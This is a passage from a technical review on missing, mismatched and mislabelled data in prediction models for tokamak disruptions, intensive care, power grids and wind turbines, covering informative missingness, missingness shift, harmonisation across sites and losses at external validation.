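A tokamak is a machine that uses magnetic fields to hold a plasma, a gas hot enough for its atoms to lose their electrons. Sometimes the plasma escapes control within milliseconds and releases its energy into the walls. Physicists train models to predict these events, called disruptions, from the machine's sensor readings. *Benchmarking Sensor Robustness in Plasma Diagnostic Models* (Gupta, 2026) examines gaps in the public records of MAST, a British tokamak that ran until 2013. The study covers 300 of the dataset's 11,573 experiments, or shots, each of which lasted two or three seconds.

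| Signal | Average share missing | Largest share missing | Shots with no signal | Where the gaps fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plasma current, coil currents | 0% | 0% | 0 | None |
| Magnetic flux loops | 3.7% | 33.3% | 0 | Varies |
| Soft X-ray cameras | 1.9% | 34.1% | 15 | Varies |
| D-alpha light from the plasma | 14.4% | 42.5% | 7 | One block at the start |
| Interferometer (plasma density) | 15.0% | 42.5% | 23 | One block at the start |

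Gupta reports that late starts removed 10–16% of the signal history overall. One trigger starts the recording of both the interferometer and the D-alpha light, so when it fires late, both recordings begin late. Gupta also reports that the two signals lost identical shares in every shot, but the match cannot be perfect because the table lists different numbers of absent signals for the two.

Gupta also writes that sensor failures cluster as a disruption approaches, but the gap counts do not support this. The largest gaps come at the start of the shot, and the study did not compare the rate of gaps shortly before disruptions with the rate at other times. Robert Granetz, a fusion physicist at MIT who advised Gupta, suggested that on other tokamaks sensors more often fail after a disruption has begun. Those failures would not harm a model that has to give its warning before the disruption.

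Gupta simulated the failures just before disruptions in this study by replacing part of each model's 150 milliseconds of sensor history with zeros. Each model then had to predict the plasma current 100 milliseconds ahead. For an LSTM, a neural network that reads a series step by step, losing the first 60% of the history left the error unchanged, but losing the last 10% more than tripled it. The share of missing data is therefore a poor guide to the harm unless we also know where the gaps are.

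The effect on alarms was just as large. With intact data, the LSTM raised an alarm before 52% of the 50 disruptions in the test, and with the last quarter of the history set to zero it raised none. Filling the gap with each channel's average raised the rate to 100%, but this doesn't show that the model recovered. All 50 test shots ended in a disruption, so Gupta could not measure false alarms, and a model that always sounded the alarm would also have scored 100%. These tests show how much damage a failure at the worst moment would do to such a model, but not how often such failures happen.

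### When a measurement means that somebody was worried

The evidence that gaps depend on the state of the thing measured is much better in hospitals, because a person decides whether to take many of the measurements. Ganatra, Shamim and colleagues (2026) point out in *Machine Learning on the Pediatric Intensive Care (PIC) Database* that a laboratory test appears in the record only when a clinical question prompts it. We can therefore learn something about the patient from the presence of a result, whatever its value. Statisticians call this informative missingness.

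The share of missing readings varies widely between tests. Lübberstedt, Braitsch and colleagues (2026), in *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer*, followed 39 common blood tests in 3,905 patients, and 43.1% of the cells in their table contained values. Creatinine, a routine measure of kidney function, was present 86% of the time, while counts of different white blood cells were present only about 12% of the time. In *Prediction Modeling from an EHR-Derived Allostatic Load Index with Informatively Missing Biomarkers* (2026), all 707 patients had a blood pressure reading, but 57% lacked haemoglobin A1c, the standard test for long-term blood sugar, and more than 99% lacked a few specialised tests.

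Sicker patients get more tests. *Hidden in plain sight* (Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues, 2014) compared 10,000 patients who had anaesthesia. Those whom anaesthetists rated class 4, meaning they had a severe, life-threatening disease, had laboratory results on 5.05 times as many days as healthy patients in class 1. A researcher who keeps only patients with plenty of data will therefore select sicker patients. The time of a test can also be a sign of illness, because staff usually draw blood early in the morning and a test at an odd hour suggests that something was wrong. According to *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine*, the time of day when staff order a test predicts death, in some cases more strongly than the test's result.

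A missing value can also be a bad sign. Catoire, Genuer and Proust-Lima (2026), in *Prediction with Missing Data*, studied 678 patients who arrived at a trauma centre in Bordeaux after high-speed accidents. Staff had not recorded whether the patient was short of oxygen for 32.7% of those with severe injuries, compared with 13.7% of the others. This works out to severe injuries in 40% of the patients with a blank and 18% of those with a recorded value. That is the opposite of what we would expect if staff skipped the measurement in patients who looked stable, as Catoire and colleagues had suggested they might.

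According to *Incorporating informatively collected laboratory data from EHR in clinical prediction models*, gaps in lab results count as missing at random only if the record fully describes how sick each patient is. If a doctor orders a test because the patient looks grey, and nobody records how the patient looked, the gaps are not missing at random.

### Two prediction targets

Suppose 10% of patients have a disease, and doctors order a certain test for 60% of the sick and 10% of the well. Among 1,000 patients, 60 of the 100 sick and 90 of the 900 well get the test. Based on the order alone, the risk of disease is 40% (60 of 150) for patients with an order and 4.7% (40 of 850) for those without one. If a model that learned this pattern is used at a hospital that tests everyone, an order no longer helps distinguish sick patients from well ones, and the risk for patients with an order is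 10%.

Catoire and colleagues argue that a developer has to choose between two quantities to predict:

- Pattern-based risk = Pr(Y | Xₒ = xₒ, M = m)
- Pattern-free risk = Pr(Y | Xₒ = xₒ)

Here Y is the outcome, Xₒ is the observed inputs, and xₒ is their values. M is the pattern of observation, a list with a 1 for each missing input and a 0 for each observed one. Pattern-based risk (originally "missingness-conditional") uses both the observed values and the fact that a doctor ordered the test, while pattern-free risk ("missingness-unconditional") uses only the values. The two are equal when the pattern adds no information about the outcome beyond the observed values.

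To see how they differ once a result arrives, suppose the test is positive for 80% of sick people and 20% of well people, whether or not a doctor would have ordered it.

| What the model knows | Pattern-based risk at the first hospital | Pattern-free risk | True risk where everyone is tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test ordered | 4.7% | 10% | Does not arise |
| Test ordered, no result yet | 40% | 10% | 10% |
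| Test ordered, positive result | 73% | 31% | 31% |

At the first hospital, the pattern-based model is more accurate. The pattern-free model's 10% estimate for a patient awaiting a result is a quarter of the true risk there. At the hospital that tests everyone, the pattern-based model estimates four times the true risk for the same patient, and more than twice the true risk for patients who test positive.

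A model often fails to learn the pattern-free figure even if it is not told about the pattern. If a developer deletes the 850 untested patients and trains on the rest, 48 of the 66 positive results come from sick patients. The model learns 48/66, or 73%, which is the pattern-based risk, although it has never seen a missing value. Catoire and colleagues show that this holds in general for models trained only on complete records. A flexible model trained on data with a constant in each blank can also learn the pattern-based risk, because it can recognise the constant.

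Pattern-free risk is harder to estimate because it depends on people whom nobody tested. For a patient with test result x, it splits into two parts:

Pr(Y | x) = Pr(Y, M = 0 | x) + Pr(Y, M = 1 | x)

The last term is about people who would have had result x but never took the test, so the data don't include their results. The table could give 31% only because the example assumed that the test works the same way in untested patients. In practice, a developer has to make a similar assumption. Catoire and colleagues show that standard statistical methods can estimate pattern-free risk if missingness depends on the outcome and the recorded inputs but not on the unseen values. The methods also require the right form of model, and may require leaving out patients whose outcome is unknown.

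### What happens when the reasons change

Zhou, Balakrishnan and Lipton (2022), in *Domain Adaptation under Missingness Shift*, formally defined missingness shift as a change in the mechanism that hides some of the inputs, while the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes, P(X, Y), stays the same. They encountered the problem in the records of a regional hospital system. Only 40.5% of 121,329 adults tested for COVID-19 had a vaccination on file, while federal data put the true share in the region between 75.7% and 90.3%. Many people had presumably been vaccinated elsewhere, such as at a pharmacy or a football stadium. If the hospital added a question about vaccination to its intake form, the recorded rate would jump without any change in patients' health.

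The records in this example do not distinguish "not vaccinated" from "unknown". Industrial data have the same problem when a system records a lost reading as zero. Zhou and colleagues prove that this can make a model useless when the pattern of missing readings changes. For example, two sensors might measure the same quantity. During training the first is nearly always dead and reads zero, so the model relies on the second. In use the second is dead and the first works. The model still gives the working sensor almost no weight, so it does no better than guessing the average.

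It can also do much worse than that. Suppose, in their general example, that the outcome is Y = 3X₁ + X₂ plus random noise of variance 1, where X₁ has mean 0 and variance 1, and X₂ = −3X₁ plus its own noise of variance 1. The two effects of X₁ cancel, so Y has a variance of only 2. A model trained on both inputs learns the correct weights, 3 and 1. If the first sensor then fails and reports zero, the prediction loses the 3X₁ term but still includes the −3X₁ in X₂. The model's mean squared error becomes 10, five times the error from always predicting the average.

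Zhou and colleagues reach a more reassuring result for models that use an indicator for each missing value. If the gaps are completely at random, or depend only on inputs that are never missing, the best predictor that uses the indicators stays the same when the rate of gaps changes. A model may still need retraining if it is too simple or has never seen some patterns of gaps. The pattern-based model in the hospital example broke down because the orders depended on the disease itself. An indicator of a failed radio link is therefore safer to use than one that reflects a doctor's worry.

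Catoire and colleagues explain that a correctly estimated pattern-free risk remains valid under either kind of missingness shift because it doesn't depend on the missingness pattern. It is less accurate than a risk estimate that uses the pattern wherever the pattern is informative and stable. *Rethinking GNNs and Missing Features* (2026), a study of neural networks for graph-structured data, describes a realistic case in which the choice matters. Gaps in the training data depend on the values or the outcome, but an automated system later collects all the data or loses readings only at random.

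The model itself may change why readings are missing. Groenwold (2020), in *Informative missingness in electronic health record systems*, calls this the curse of knowing. Once doctors learn that ordering a test predicts the outcome, they may order it more widely, and the order stops being a sign of concern. Something similar could happen in a power plant if engineers fit extra vibration probes only to turbines they already distrust. The presence of a probe would predict failure, and the company might respond by fitting probes to the whole fleet. The model could then mistake healthy turbines for ones the engineers distrusted.

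### For and against using the pattern

Many developers add a missingness indicator for each input, because it is easy and often improves predictions. *Comparing methods for handling missing data in electronic health records* (2025) gives the usual reason for using them in hospitals, which is that the absence of a test reflects the patient's needs and the clinician's judgement. In one sepsis model reviewed by Ganatra and colleagues, each test had four possible values: low, normal, high and "no record".

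Jeanselme, Martin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* that ignoring the pattern of missing data does not even make a model easier to transfer to a new setting. They used data on 31,692 intensive care patients from one Boston hospital, including 21 laboratory tests from each patient's first day. Patients admitted at weekends who went on to do well had fewer tests than similar weekday patients, so the pattern of missing tests differed naturally between the two groups. The researchers trained each model on weekday patients, tested it on weekend patients, and compared it with the same type of model trained on weekend patients. They defined the transfer loss as the difference between the two models' C-index scores, which are like AUROC scores for survival times.

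The network that ignored the pattern had an average transfer loss of 0.016, compared with 0.011 for a similar network that received indicators and the time since the last test. The study's own network, which also learned to predict which tests would come next and when, had a loss of 0.011 too. The standard deviations were about 0.01, so the differences could easily be due to chance. A simpler model that counted tests did slightly worse (0.017) than one that used only the latest results (0.015). Overall, ignoring the pattern brought no visible benefit. But a weekend is a mild shift, because the hospital and computer system stay the same, so the result is weak evidence about a move to a hospital that tests everyone.

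Cobler-Lichter, Delamater and colleagues (2025), in *MIASurviveMTP*, left out the indicators for missing values. Their model, trained on records from US trauma centres, predicts death within six hours for injured patients who need large blood transfusions. They worried that hospitals would change their charting, for instance by copying height and weight automatically from earlier visits, and that a model relying on blanks "may fail silently".

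Their results also show how hard it is to keep the pattern of missing values out of a model. Height was one of the model's important inputs, although there is no good reason why tall or short patients should die sooner. It probably mattered because staff have no time to measure the most badly injured patients. The developers had filled each blank with the median height, so the model could treat the median as a sign of an emergency. When they filled height, weight and temperature with random plausible values instead, the AUROC on arrival fell from 0.901 to 0.870. Some of the loss may come from the noise that random values add, but much of it probably comes from removing information the model had been getting from the blanks. Four hours into treatment, with more information available, the drop was smaller, from 0.943 to 0.929.

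Indicators seem the better choice when a model will stay at the site that supplied its data and nobody plans to change how that site takes measurements. The case for leaving them out is strongest when a vendor plans to sell the model to many sites, or when a plant is about to automate its readings. A developer who leaves them out should still check, as in the test with random heights, whether the model has found the pattern some other way.

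### Auditing the gaps

An auditor can start with the share of values missing, broken down in four ways.

| Break down by | What to look for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Channels that disappear together | Two MAST signals with one late trigger |
| Time | Blocks at the start of a run, weekends, a sudden change after a certain date | Fewer tests for some weekend patients |
| Operating state | A rate that rises with load, heat or speed | A connector that shakes loose at high load |
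| Outcome | A different rate before failures or deaths | Oxygen status blank for 33% of severe injuries and 14% of others |

An overall missing rate can hide differences between operating states. Suppose a turbine's record covers 10,000 hours and 4% of the temperatures are missing. If 75 of the gaps fall in 7,500 hours at low load and 325 in 2,500 hours at high load, the missing rate is 1% at low load and 13% at high load. The auditor should define the operating states using a channel that rarely fails, such as load. Listing the last value before each gap also helps. If most gaps begin just after the temperature passes 80 °C, heat is a likely cause.

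Then the auditor should talk to the people who run the equipment, who may already know the cause, and ask them what a blank means. It could mean that the sensor failed, that somebody switched it off, or that nobody took a reading. The auditor should also ask whether the system ever writes a zero or repeats the last value when it has no reading, who decides when to take a measurement and what prompts them, and whether any of this will change in the next year or two. At the MAST tokamak, someone who knew about the shared trigger could have quickly explained the largest gaps.

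These conversations matter because the data alone cannot show why readings are missing. A table can show that gaps are not completely at random, for example if they are thirteen times as common at high load. But it cannot show whether they also depend on the missing values, because those values are not there to check, so it cannot prove that values are missing at random. The sensor that recorded 60, 70 and 80 °C and then stopped may have failed from the heat as the machine went on to 90 and 100 °C. Or the machine may have tripped, cut the sensor's power, and cooled to 70 and 60 °C. Either way, the table holds the same three numbers and two blanks, so no statistical test on it can tell which happened. Catoire and colleagues note that nobody can check in practice whether a statistical model of gaps that depend on the missing values is valid.

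Choosing between the two explanations requires evidence from outside the table. The sensor's data sheet may give a maximum temperature, or a second thermometer or the device's own memory may hold the lost readings. A hospital can test a random sample of the patients whom doctors would not have tested. If none of this is possible, the auditor can calculate the result under each explanation. Here the five-hour mean is 80 °C if the machine kept heating and 68 °C if it tripped. If the plant requires an inspection when the mean exceeds 75 °C, the decision depends on the two missing readings, and somebody should check the machine.

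## Combining records from different devices, standards and sites

A single plant may have too few failures to train a model on, and a small hospital may have too few patients. Developers therefore combine records from several sites, or train a model at one site and use it at another. Both approaches assume that columns with the same name hold the same thing at every site, but those columns often differ.

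### Four kinds of mismatch

| Mismatch | Power grid | Industrial plant | Hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format and naming | Neighbouring control centres use different names for the line that joins them | One maker's turbine stores a bearing temperature as "GbxBrgTmp", another's as "T_17" | "Creat", "SCr" and "creatinine, serum" are the same test |
| Units and calibration | Voltage in kilovolts, or as a fraction of the normal voltage | Pressure above a vacuum, or above the surrounding air, which differ by about 1 bar | Creatinine in mg/dL or µmol/L |
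| Sampling rate and clock | One substation's clock runs a millisecond late | Vibration 10,000 times a second, or a ten-minute average | A bedside monitor that nobody reset for summer time |
| Meaning | "Load" before or after subtracting the output of rooftop solar panels | "Wind speed" measured behind the blades, or corrected to undisturbed air | Inspired oxygen left blank, or entered as 21%, for patients breathing room air |

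Naming differences are the least dangerous mismatch, because a program that cannot find a column usually stops. Unit errors are easy to catch only when the conversion factor is large. Creatinine, for example, has a molar mass of 113.1 g/mol, so 1 mg/dL equals 88.4 µmol/L, and a healthy 80 µmol/L is 0.9 mg/dL. If a developer forgets to convert that value, the patient seems to have 80 mg/dL, which a range check will reject.

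Confusing haemoglobin units is more dangerous because the conversion factor is only 1.6. Dutch hospitals report haemoglobin in mmol/L and American ones in g/dL. A value of 8 is roughly normal in mmol/L (12.9 g/dL) but means serious anaemia in g/dL, and a range check would accept it in either unit.

Thresholds need converting too. One criterion for acute kidney injury is a rise in creatinine of 0.3 mg/dL within 48 hours, which *Development and external validation of an interpretable early prediction model* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives as 26.5 µmol/L. A program that applied the 0.3 threshold to values in µmol/L would diagnose kidney injury in almost everyone, since ordinary readings vary by more than 0.3 µmol/L. The appendix to *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* (Londschien, Burger and colleagues, 2025) gives a threshold for severe kidney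 injury as 4.0 mmol/L, but the clinical guideline has 4.0 mg/dL, so the printed figure is about 11 times too high. It is probably a misprint, but anyone who copied it into code would miss nearly every case that depends on it.

Clock errors matter most on the grid. PMUs measure the phase angle of the voltage, which is how far the wave has moved through its cycle at an agreed instant. At 50 Hz a cycle lasts 20 milliseconds, so a clock that is 1 millisecond off shifts the angle by 1/20 of 360 degrees, or 18 degrees. The power flowing along a line is roughly proportional to the sine of the angle difference between its ends. If the true difference is 10 degrees, the clock error turns it into 28 or −8 degrees. The calculated flow is then either 2.7 times the true flow, or 80% of the true flow but in the wrong direction. The usual standard for PMUs allows a total error of 1%, and a clock error of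 32 microseconds alone reaches that limit.

Sampling too slowly can also create signals that don't exist. If a fault makes a machine vibrate 120 times a second and a recorder samples it 100 times a second, the record shows a vibration of 20 times a second. A model trained at a plant with much faster recorders would look for the fault at 120.

### What the standards fix

Standards bodies have dealt mostly with names, formats and units. Five standards matter most for the applications covered here.

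| Standard | Used for | What it fixes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61850 | Devices in substations | Names for equipment and measurements, with a time stamp and quality flag on each value | Many items are optional, and makers can add their own |
| Common Information Model (CIM) | Exchanging descriptions of a grid | How to describe lines, transformers and their connections | Whether the description matches the grid today |
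| OPC UA | Machines and software in plants | How to send a value with its data type, status and time | Names, and often units, unless the makers of that kind of machine have agreed on them |
| FHIR | Sending health records between systems | The layout of a record, with places for a code, value, unit and time | An observation needs only a status and a code, and hospitals may use local codes |
| OMOP | Research databases of health records | Common tables and a common vocabulary of medical concepts | How well staff match local codes to the vocabulary, and whether they convert units |

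*Data Harmonization Methods and Data Quality Assessment for Integrating Routinely Collected Data* reviewed 69 studies that combined health records. Of these, 58% used established data standards and 29% matched one database's variables to another's. Only ten studies reported matching terms by hand.

Two systems can comply with the same standard and still disagree. Until 2011, the IEEE standard for phasor measurement units (PMUs) set accuracy limits only for steady signals, so devices from two makers could both pass and then report different values during a disturbance, when operators need the readings most.

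*Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare* (Bohlen, Rosenberger and colleagues, 2026) uses 94,458 records from a Boston hospital and 25,062 from one in Dresden, with 28 variables that both hospitals had. After the units were aligned, the fraction of oxygen in the air a patient breathes still averaged 55% in Boston and 31% in Dresden. It was missing for 46% of Boston patients but 1% of those in Dresden, probably because Dresden staff enter 21%, the figure for ordinary air, when a patient is not on a ventilator.

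As a result, models trained in Boston associated a lower oxygen fraction with a higher risk of death, while models trained in Dresden associated it with a lower risk. Both columns have a correct name and unit, so a FHIR record or an OMOP table would accept either. They would probably also pass *CMEO*, a scheme that compares the codes, units, timing and permitted values of two variables to judge whether they match before anyone moves patient data.

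Comparing averages would have exposed the oxygen problem but missed the one with albumin, a blood protein that had similar distributions in both hospitals. Models trained in Boston associated high albumin with survival, as the medical literature does, while those trained in Dresden learned the reverse. Bohlen and colleagues found this only by plotting the relationship each model had learned.

### Harmonisation, step by step

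Harmonisation means converting records from different sources to common names, units, time steps and definitions. It usually takes four steps, and each one discards some information.

Mapping each local name to a shared one discards distinctions. *Using electronic patient records to assess the effect* describes a trial that merged the many descriptions of a birth in four record systems into three categories. Burger, Sergeev and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Foundation Models for Critical Care Time Series*, grouped individual drugs into broader treatments so that more hospitals would have data on each. One way to limit this loss is to leave the raw record unchanged and build the harmonised version as a separate view of it, as the developers of a stroke registry did in *A Neuro-Informatics Pipeline for Cerebrovascular Disease*.

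Mapping can also put one quantity under another's name. Bohlen and colleagues report a higher average urea nitrogen in Dresden than in Boston (41.4 against 26.3 mg/dL), although creatinine, which tends to rise with it, was lower in Dresden (1.07 against 1.43). Many German laboratories report urea, which weighs 2.14 times as much as the nitrogen it contains. Dividing the Dresden figure by 2.14 gives 19.3, which makes the ratio to creatinine about 18 in both hospitals. The averages don't prove that the column holds urea, but they are a reason to ask the laboratory. A routine check, used in *Development and validation of an open-source pipeline for automatic population*, is to list when each mapped variable first and last appears, how many patients have it, and its smallest and largest values.

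Converting values to common units loses precision if the results are rounded. At one decimal place, every creatinine value from about 75 to 84 µmol/L becomes 0.9 mg/dL. Conversion can also mean adopting the other site's limits. The Boston data omit exact ages above 90 to protect patients' identities, so Bohlen and colleagues capped the Dresden ages at 90 too.

Resampling puts every record on the same time grid, but averaging over longer intervals can hide short events. Suppose a patient's mean arterial pressure is 80 mmHg in ten of an hour's five-minute readings and 50 in the other two. The hourly average is 75, above the usual target of 65, so the resampled record doesn't show the ten minutes of dangerously low pressure. Repeating an hourly reading across twelve five-minute slots produces unchanging values that look like the output of a stuck sensor.

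Burger and colleagues used time grids of 5 or 60 minutes, depending on the source. Kidney-failure models transferred especially well between the hospitals in Bern, Amsterdam and Salzburg, which all had five-minute data, and the researchers concluded that resolution matters. But all three hospitals are also in Europe, so similar treatment of patients could explain the result equally well.

The last step keeps only the variables that every source has. Bohlen and colleagues also left out drugs, treatments and reasons for admission, because these reflect local habits. That probably makes a model easier to use at other sites, but it removes some of the best evidence about how ill a patient is.

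This step can discard patients too. Xu and colleagues developed their kidney-injury model at a Chinese hospital and tested it on the Boston data. They retrained it on the variables that both sites recorded, then excluded Boston patients who lacked more than four of them. That cut the test group from 40,960 patients to 3,850. The reported AUROC was 0.953 in China and 0.859 in Boston. Without the filter, the Boston AUROC was slightly lower. The 0.859 therefore covers only about one in eleven eligible Boston patients, and patients with full records tend to be sicker.

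Variables that sites share may also be missing at very different rates. Respiratory rate was missing for 42% of Dresden patients and 0.2% of Boston patients, while lactate, a blood marker of poor circulation, was missing for 0.3% in Dresden and 40% in Boston. When a model is moved between the two hospitals, the pattern of missing data changes sharply even though every column matches.

### How much models lose at new hospitals

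The broadest evidence is a meta-analysis by Rockenschaub, Akay and colleagues (2025), *External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU*. They found 572 studies, published up to December 2023, that used machine learning to predict deterioration in intensive care. Only 84 (14.7%) included external validation, a test at a hospital that supplied none of the training data, and 82 of those reported an AUROC. On average, the AUROC was 0.037 lower at the new hospital (95% interval 0.027 to 0.052). Changes ranged from a loss of 0.391 to a gain of 0.140. About half of the models lost more than 0.05, and about one in twenty gained more than 0.05.

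We cannot tell from the average how much of the loss comes from mismatched data, because each test changed the patients, the treatment and the recording system at once. A change of patients alone can have a large effect. Suppose a model sorts patients into three groups with a 1%, 10% or 40% risk of death, and that these risks are exactly right at two hospitals with perfect data. Hospital A has 1,000 patients in each group, and the AUROC is 0.81. Hospital B treats low-risk patients on ordinary wards, so its intensive care unit has only the other two groups, and the AUROC is 0.70. This drop of 0.11 is three times the average in the meta-analysis, and it comes entirely from the difference in patients.

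Differences between patients can also hide a loss in performance. An earlier study, *From Single-Hospital to Multi-Centre Applications* (Rockenschaub, Hilbert and colleagues, 2023), trained a sepsis model on eICU, a database from about 200 American hospitals. The model seemed to improve when moved, scoring 0.749 on eICU and 0.769 on MIMIC-IV, the Boston database that Bohlen and colleagues used. But a model trained on the Boston data scored 0.824 there, so the imported model was 0.055 worse than a local one, a loss that comparing its own two scores would miss. In the made-up example above, the local model would also score 0.70, which would show that the imported one had lost nothing.

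Even this comparison doesn't isolate the data problem, because a local model also learns local treatment habits. To isolate it, a team would have to test the same model on a hospital's raw records and on the harmonised records of the same patients. The multi-site studies below all harmonise first, so they measure only the performance loss that remains after harmonisation.

Two other features of the meta-analysis probably make the average look better than it should. MIMIC or eICU appeared in 70 of the 84 validated studies, so much of the evidence comes from moving models between a few well-organised American sources. AUROC also tends to understate losses in performance. In a 2019 sepsis competition, the models' AUROC fell only mildly at a new hospital, but they scored worse there than making no predictions at all on a measure that rewarded timely alarms.

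External validation has become more common since then. Mazza, Neri and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction in Intensive Care Unit*, found it in 27 of 75 studies of sepsis patients. Models still perform worse on data from other hospitals. *TWICE* (2026), a model that forecasts how a patient's condition will develop, averaged an AUROC of 0.830 across 17 tasks at its home hospitals, 0.737 in Boston and 0.763 in eICU. The strongest conventional model's AUROC fell about as much in Boston and more in eICU, which suggests that differences between the databases caused the drop. The model for predicting death in *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model* (2026) fell from 0.878 in Boston to 0.809 in eICU without retraining.

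### Does training on several sites recover the loss?

Burger and colleagues harmonised more than 600,000 stays from the United States, Europe and China. On a map that places similar records close together, the harmonised records still clustered by hospital, so harmonisation had not made the sources alike. They then trained models on one source, on all the others, and on all the sources together. The table gives the AUROC for predicting circulatory failure within eight hours with boosted decision trees, the best type of model overall.

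| Tested at | Trained there only | Trained on the other sources | Trained on all sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 0.956 | 0.945 | 0.951 |
| About 200 US hospitals | 0.960 | 0.952 | 0.956 |
| Bern | 0.926 | 0.915 | 0.928 |
| Amsterdam | 0.975 | 0.959 | 0.977 |
| Salzburg | 0.916 | 0.888 | 0.917 |
| Hangzhou (children) | 0.968 | 0.875 | 0.921 |
| Zigong, China | 0.935 | 0.890 | 0.891 |

At the Western sites, a model trained without a hospital's data scored within 0.03 of one trained locally. Adding that hospital's data closed the whole gap in Europe and about half of it in the United States. In China, it closed half the gap at the children's hospital, where most patients are infants, and almost none of it in Zigong. Both Chinese sources are small, so the combined model was trained mostly on data from Western adults.

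The earlier study by Rockenschaub and colleagues, which used four harmonised sources, was less encouraging. Moving a kidney-injury model from Amsterdam to eICU lowered its performance score by 0.21. Training on several sources usually did about as well as training on the best single source, which is useful because a hospital can't know in advance which source will be best. But the pooled models often overestimated risk, so a hospital would have to recalibrate them before relying on any threshold.

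Some training methods are designed to find rules that hold at every site. Rockenschaub and colleagues tested five, and none consistently beat ordinary pooling. One raised the AUROC for kidney injury in Bern from 0.683 to 0.754, about halfway to the local model's 0.826, but made predictions worse at the other three sources.

Londschien and colleagues had a little more success, using nine databases with 400,000 patients. Their method, anchor regression, minimises

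Σ (all squared errors) + (γ − 1) Σₑ nₑ r̄ₑ²

where nₑ is the number of records from site e and r̄ₑ is the model's average error there. With γ = 1 this is ordinary least squares. A larger γ penalises a model that predicts too high at one site and too low at another. If it is 2 units too high for 100 records at one hospital and 2 too low for 100 at another, its average error is zero, but with γ = 2 the penalty is 100 × 4 + 100 × 4 = 800. When the researchers predicted creatinine a day ahead with a version based on decision trees, the mean squared error fell by about 1% at four of the new sites and 3% at the children's hospital. They found γ hard to choose, because the usual way of setting it gave values too small for the most unusual hospitals.

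### What outside data are worth to a hospital with its own

Londschien and colleagues also estimated how many local patients the outside data could replace. For five of their sources, a model trained elsewhere did as well as one trained on roughly 1,500 to 15,000 local patients. A hospital with fewer patients than that gets the best results by adjusting the outside model to its own data, or by using the model unchanged if it has hardly any data. Beyond about 10,000 to 50,000 local patients, the outside data added nothing. For predicting blood results at the children's hospital, the outside data could replace only about 100 local patients.

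Bohlen and colleagues found that outside data stopped helping much sooner. When they predicted deaths in Dresden, adding all the Boston data no longer helped once they had about 500 local patients for logistic regression, 1,250 for a moderately flexible model and 4,250 for boosted trees. This is probably because they pooled the local records with a larger number from one foreign hospital, whereas Londschien and colleagues started from several outside sources and then adjusted the model to the local patients.

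Simple models also transferred better in the Dresden study. When death-prediction models were moved between hospitals, logistic regression lost 0.06 in either direction and a neural network lost 0.10 to 0.12. Predicting long stays was harder. Models lost 0.15 to 0.20 going from Boston to Dresden but only 0.01 to 0.09 the other way, and converting units won't fix that if the two hospitals discharge patients by different rules. *External evaluation of the Dynamic Criticality Index* found a similar problem. Models trained on many hospitals to predict which children would need intensive care did much worse at one new hospital. Retraining there with identical variables and methods worked very well, so the variables were adequate but their relationships to the outcome had changed. Whether a child is in intensive care depends partly on beds and staffing.

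Larger models may change when outside data help. *PULSE-ICU* (2025), trained on the Boston data, scored only about 0.65 on average at new sites. After adjustment on 30% of the local data, it beat models trained from scratch on all of it, except in eICU. *A Foundation Model for Intensive Care* describes ICareFM, trained on 650,000 harmonised stays from the United States, Europe and China. ICareFM's developers had harmonised 1.1 million stays by August 2026, according to a talk announced by CAIM (2026), a medical AI centre in Vienna. At a German hospital, the adapted model beat local models trained on more than 60,000 stays, above the range where Londschien and colleagues found that outside data stop helping. Adapting a model still takes work at each site. *ICU readmission and mortality risk prediction*, which covers a tool already used in three Dutch hospitals, describes local implementation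 as time-consuming and costly.

### Moving models between wind farms and pumping stations

Energy companies also struggle to combine records from different sites, and less of their data is public. A wind turbine's power curve gives its expected output at each wind speed, and engineers use it to spot turbines that produce too little. Below full output, a turbine's power rises roughly with the cube of wind speed. Suppose the sensors at one farm read 5% lower than those at another because they sit behind the blades. The other farm's curve would then predict only about 86% of a healthy turbine's output (0.95³ ≈ 0.86). Even a turbine that had lost 10% of its output would still seem to beat the curve.

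*Domain-Adapted Power Curve for Cross-Farm Applications* (2026) trained power curves on 59 turbines and tested them on a separate cluster of seven the following year. The study's transfer method did better than borrowing data from the nearest turbines. For two of the three kinds of model, the gap was much larger than in a test on single turbines that still had close neighbours in the training data. However, the two groups were not separate farms, and the researchers acknowledge that the groups were too close together to behave as if they were. The groups probably also shared a turbine type and a recording system, so the test provides little evidence about mismatched data.

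Another approach avoids the units by converting each machine's readings into departures from its own normal behaviour. If one gearbox normally runs at 60 °C and another at 45 °C, both with a standard deviation of 5 °C, readings of 75 °C and 60 °C respectively both become a score of 3. This cancels a constant bias or a difference in scale, but it discards the absolute temperature, so a gearbox that has always run too hot looks normal. *Supervised Transfer Learning Framework for Fault Diagnosis in Wind Turbines* (2024) used anomaly signals of this general kind. The framework was trained on five turbines in four wind parks and tested on two others, one of them in a new park. Two test turbines are too few to estimate how often such a transfer fails.

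*Continuous Test-time Domain Adaptation for Efficient Fault Detection under Evolving Operating Conditions* (2024) comes closest to a full transfer test. It moved a fault detector from one pumping station to another and let it keep adjusting to the new pump's data. The detector raised the alarm for a seal leak earlier than the unadjusted model and two other adaptation methods, with false alarms on 1% of normal readings. This result covers only one fault on one pump. A detector that keeps adjusting also shares a weakness with Klymenko's drift check, because it can come to treat a leak as normal if the leak grows slowly enough.

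## Checking the labels

The pumping-station test could be judged a success only because somebody knew when the seal had begun to leak. Developers seldom have labels that good. Most labels come from records that people kept for another purpose, such as getting a machine repaired or a hospital paid. Training on wrong labels teaches a model the wrong rule, and testing on them gives even a good model the wrong score.

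### Where labels come from

| Source | What prompts an entry | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|
| Operator log | Somebody notices a problem | Rounded or late times, and nothing at all on a busy shift |
| Controller fault code | A reading crosses a limit | The time is exact, but damage began earlier, and a faulty sensor can trip the code |
| Maintenance record | A technician opens or closes a job | The date of the repair instead of the fault, preventive replacements entered as failures, quick repairs left out |
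| Billing code | A clerk codes the stay after discharge | No time of onset, and choices that follow payment rules |
| Clinical definition | A program finds a set combination of results and orders | Rival definitions pick out different patients |

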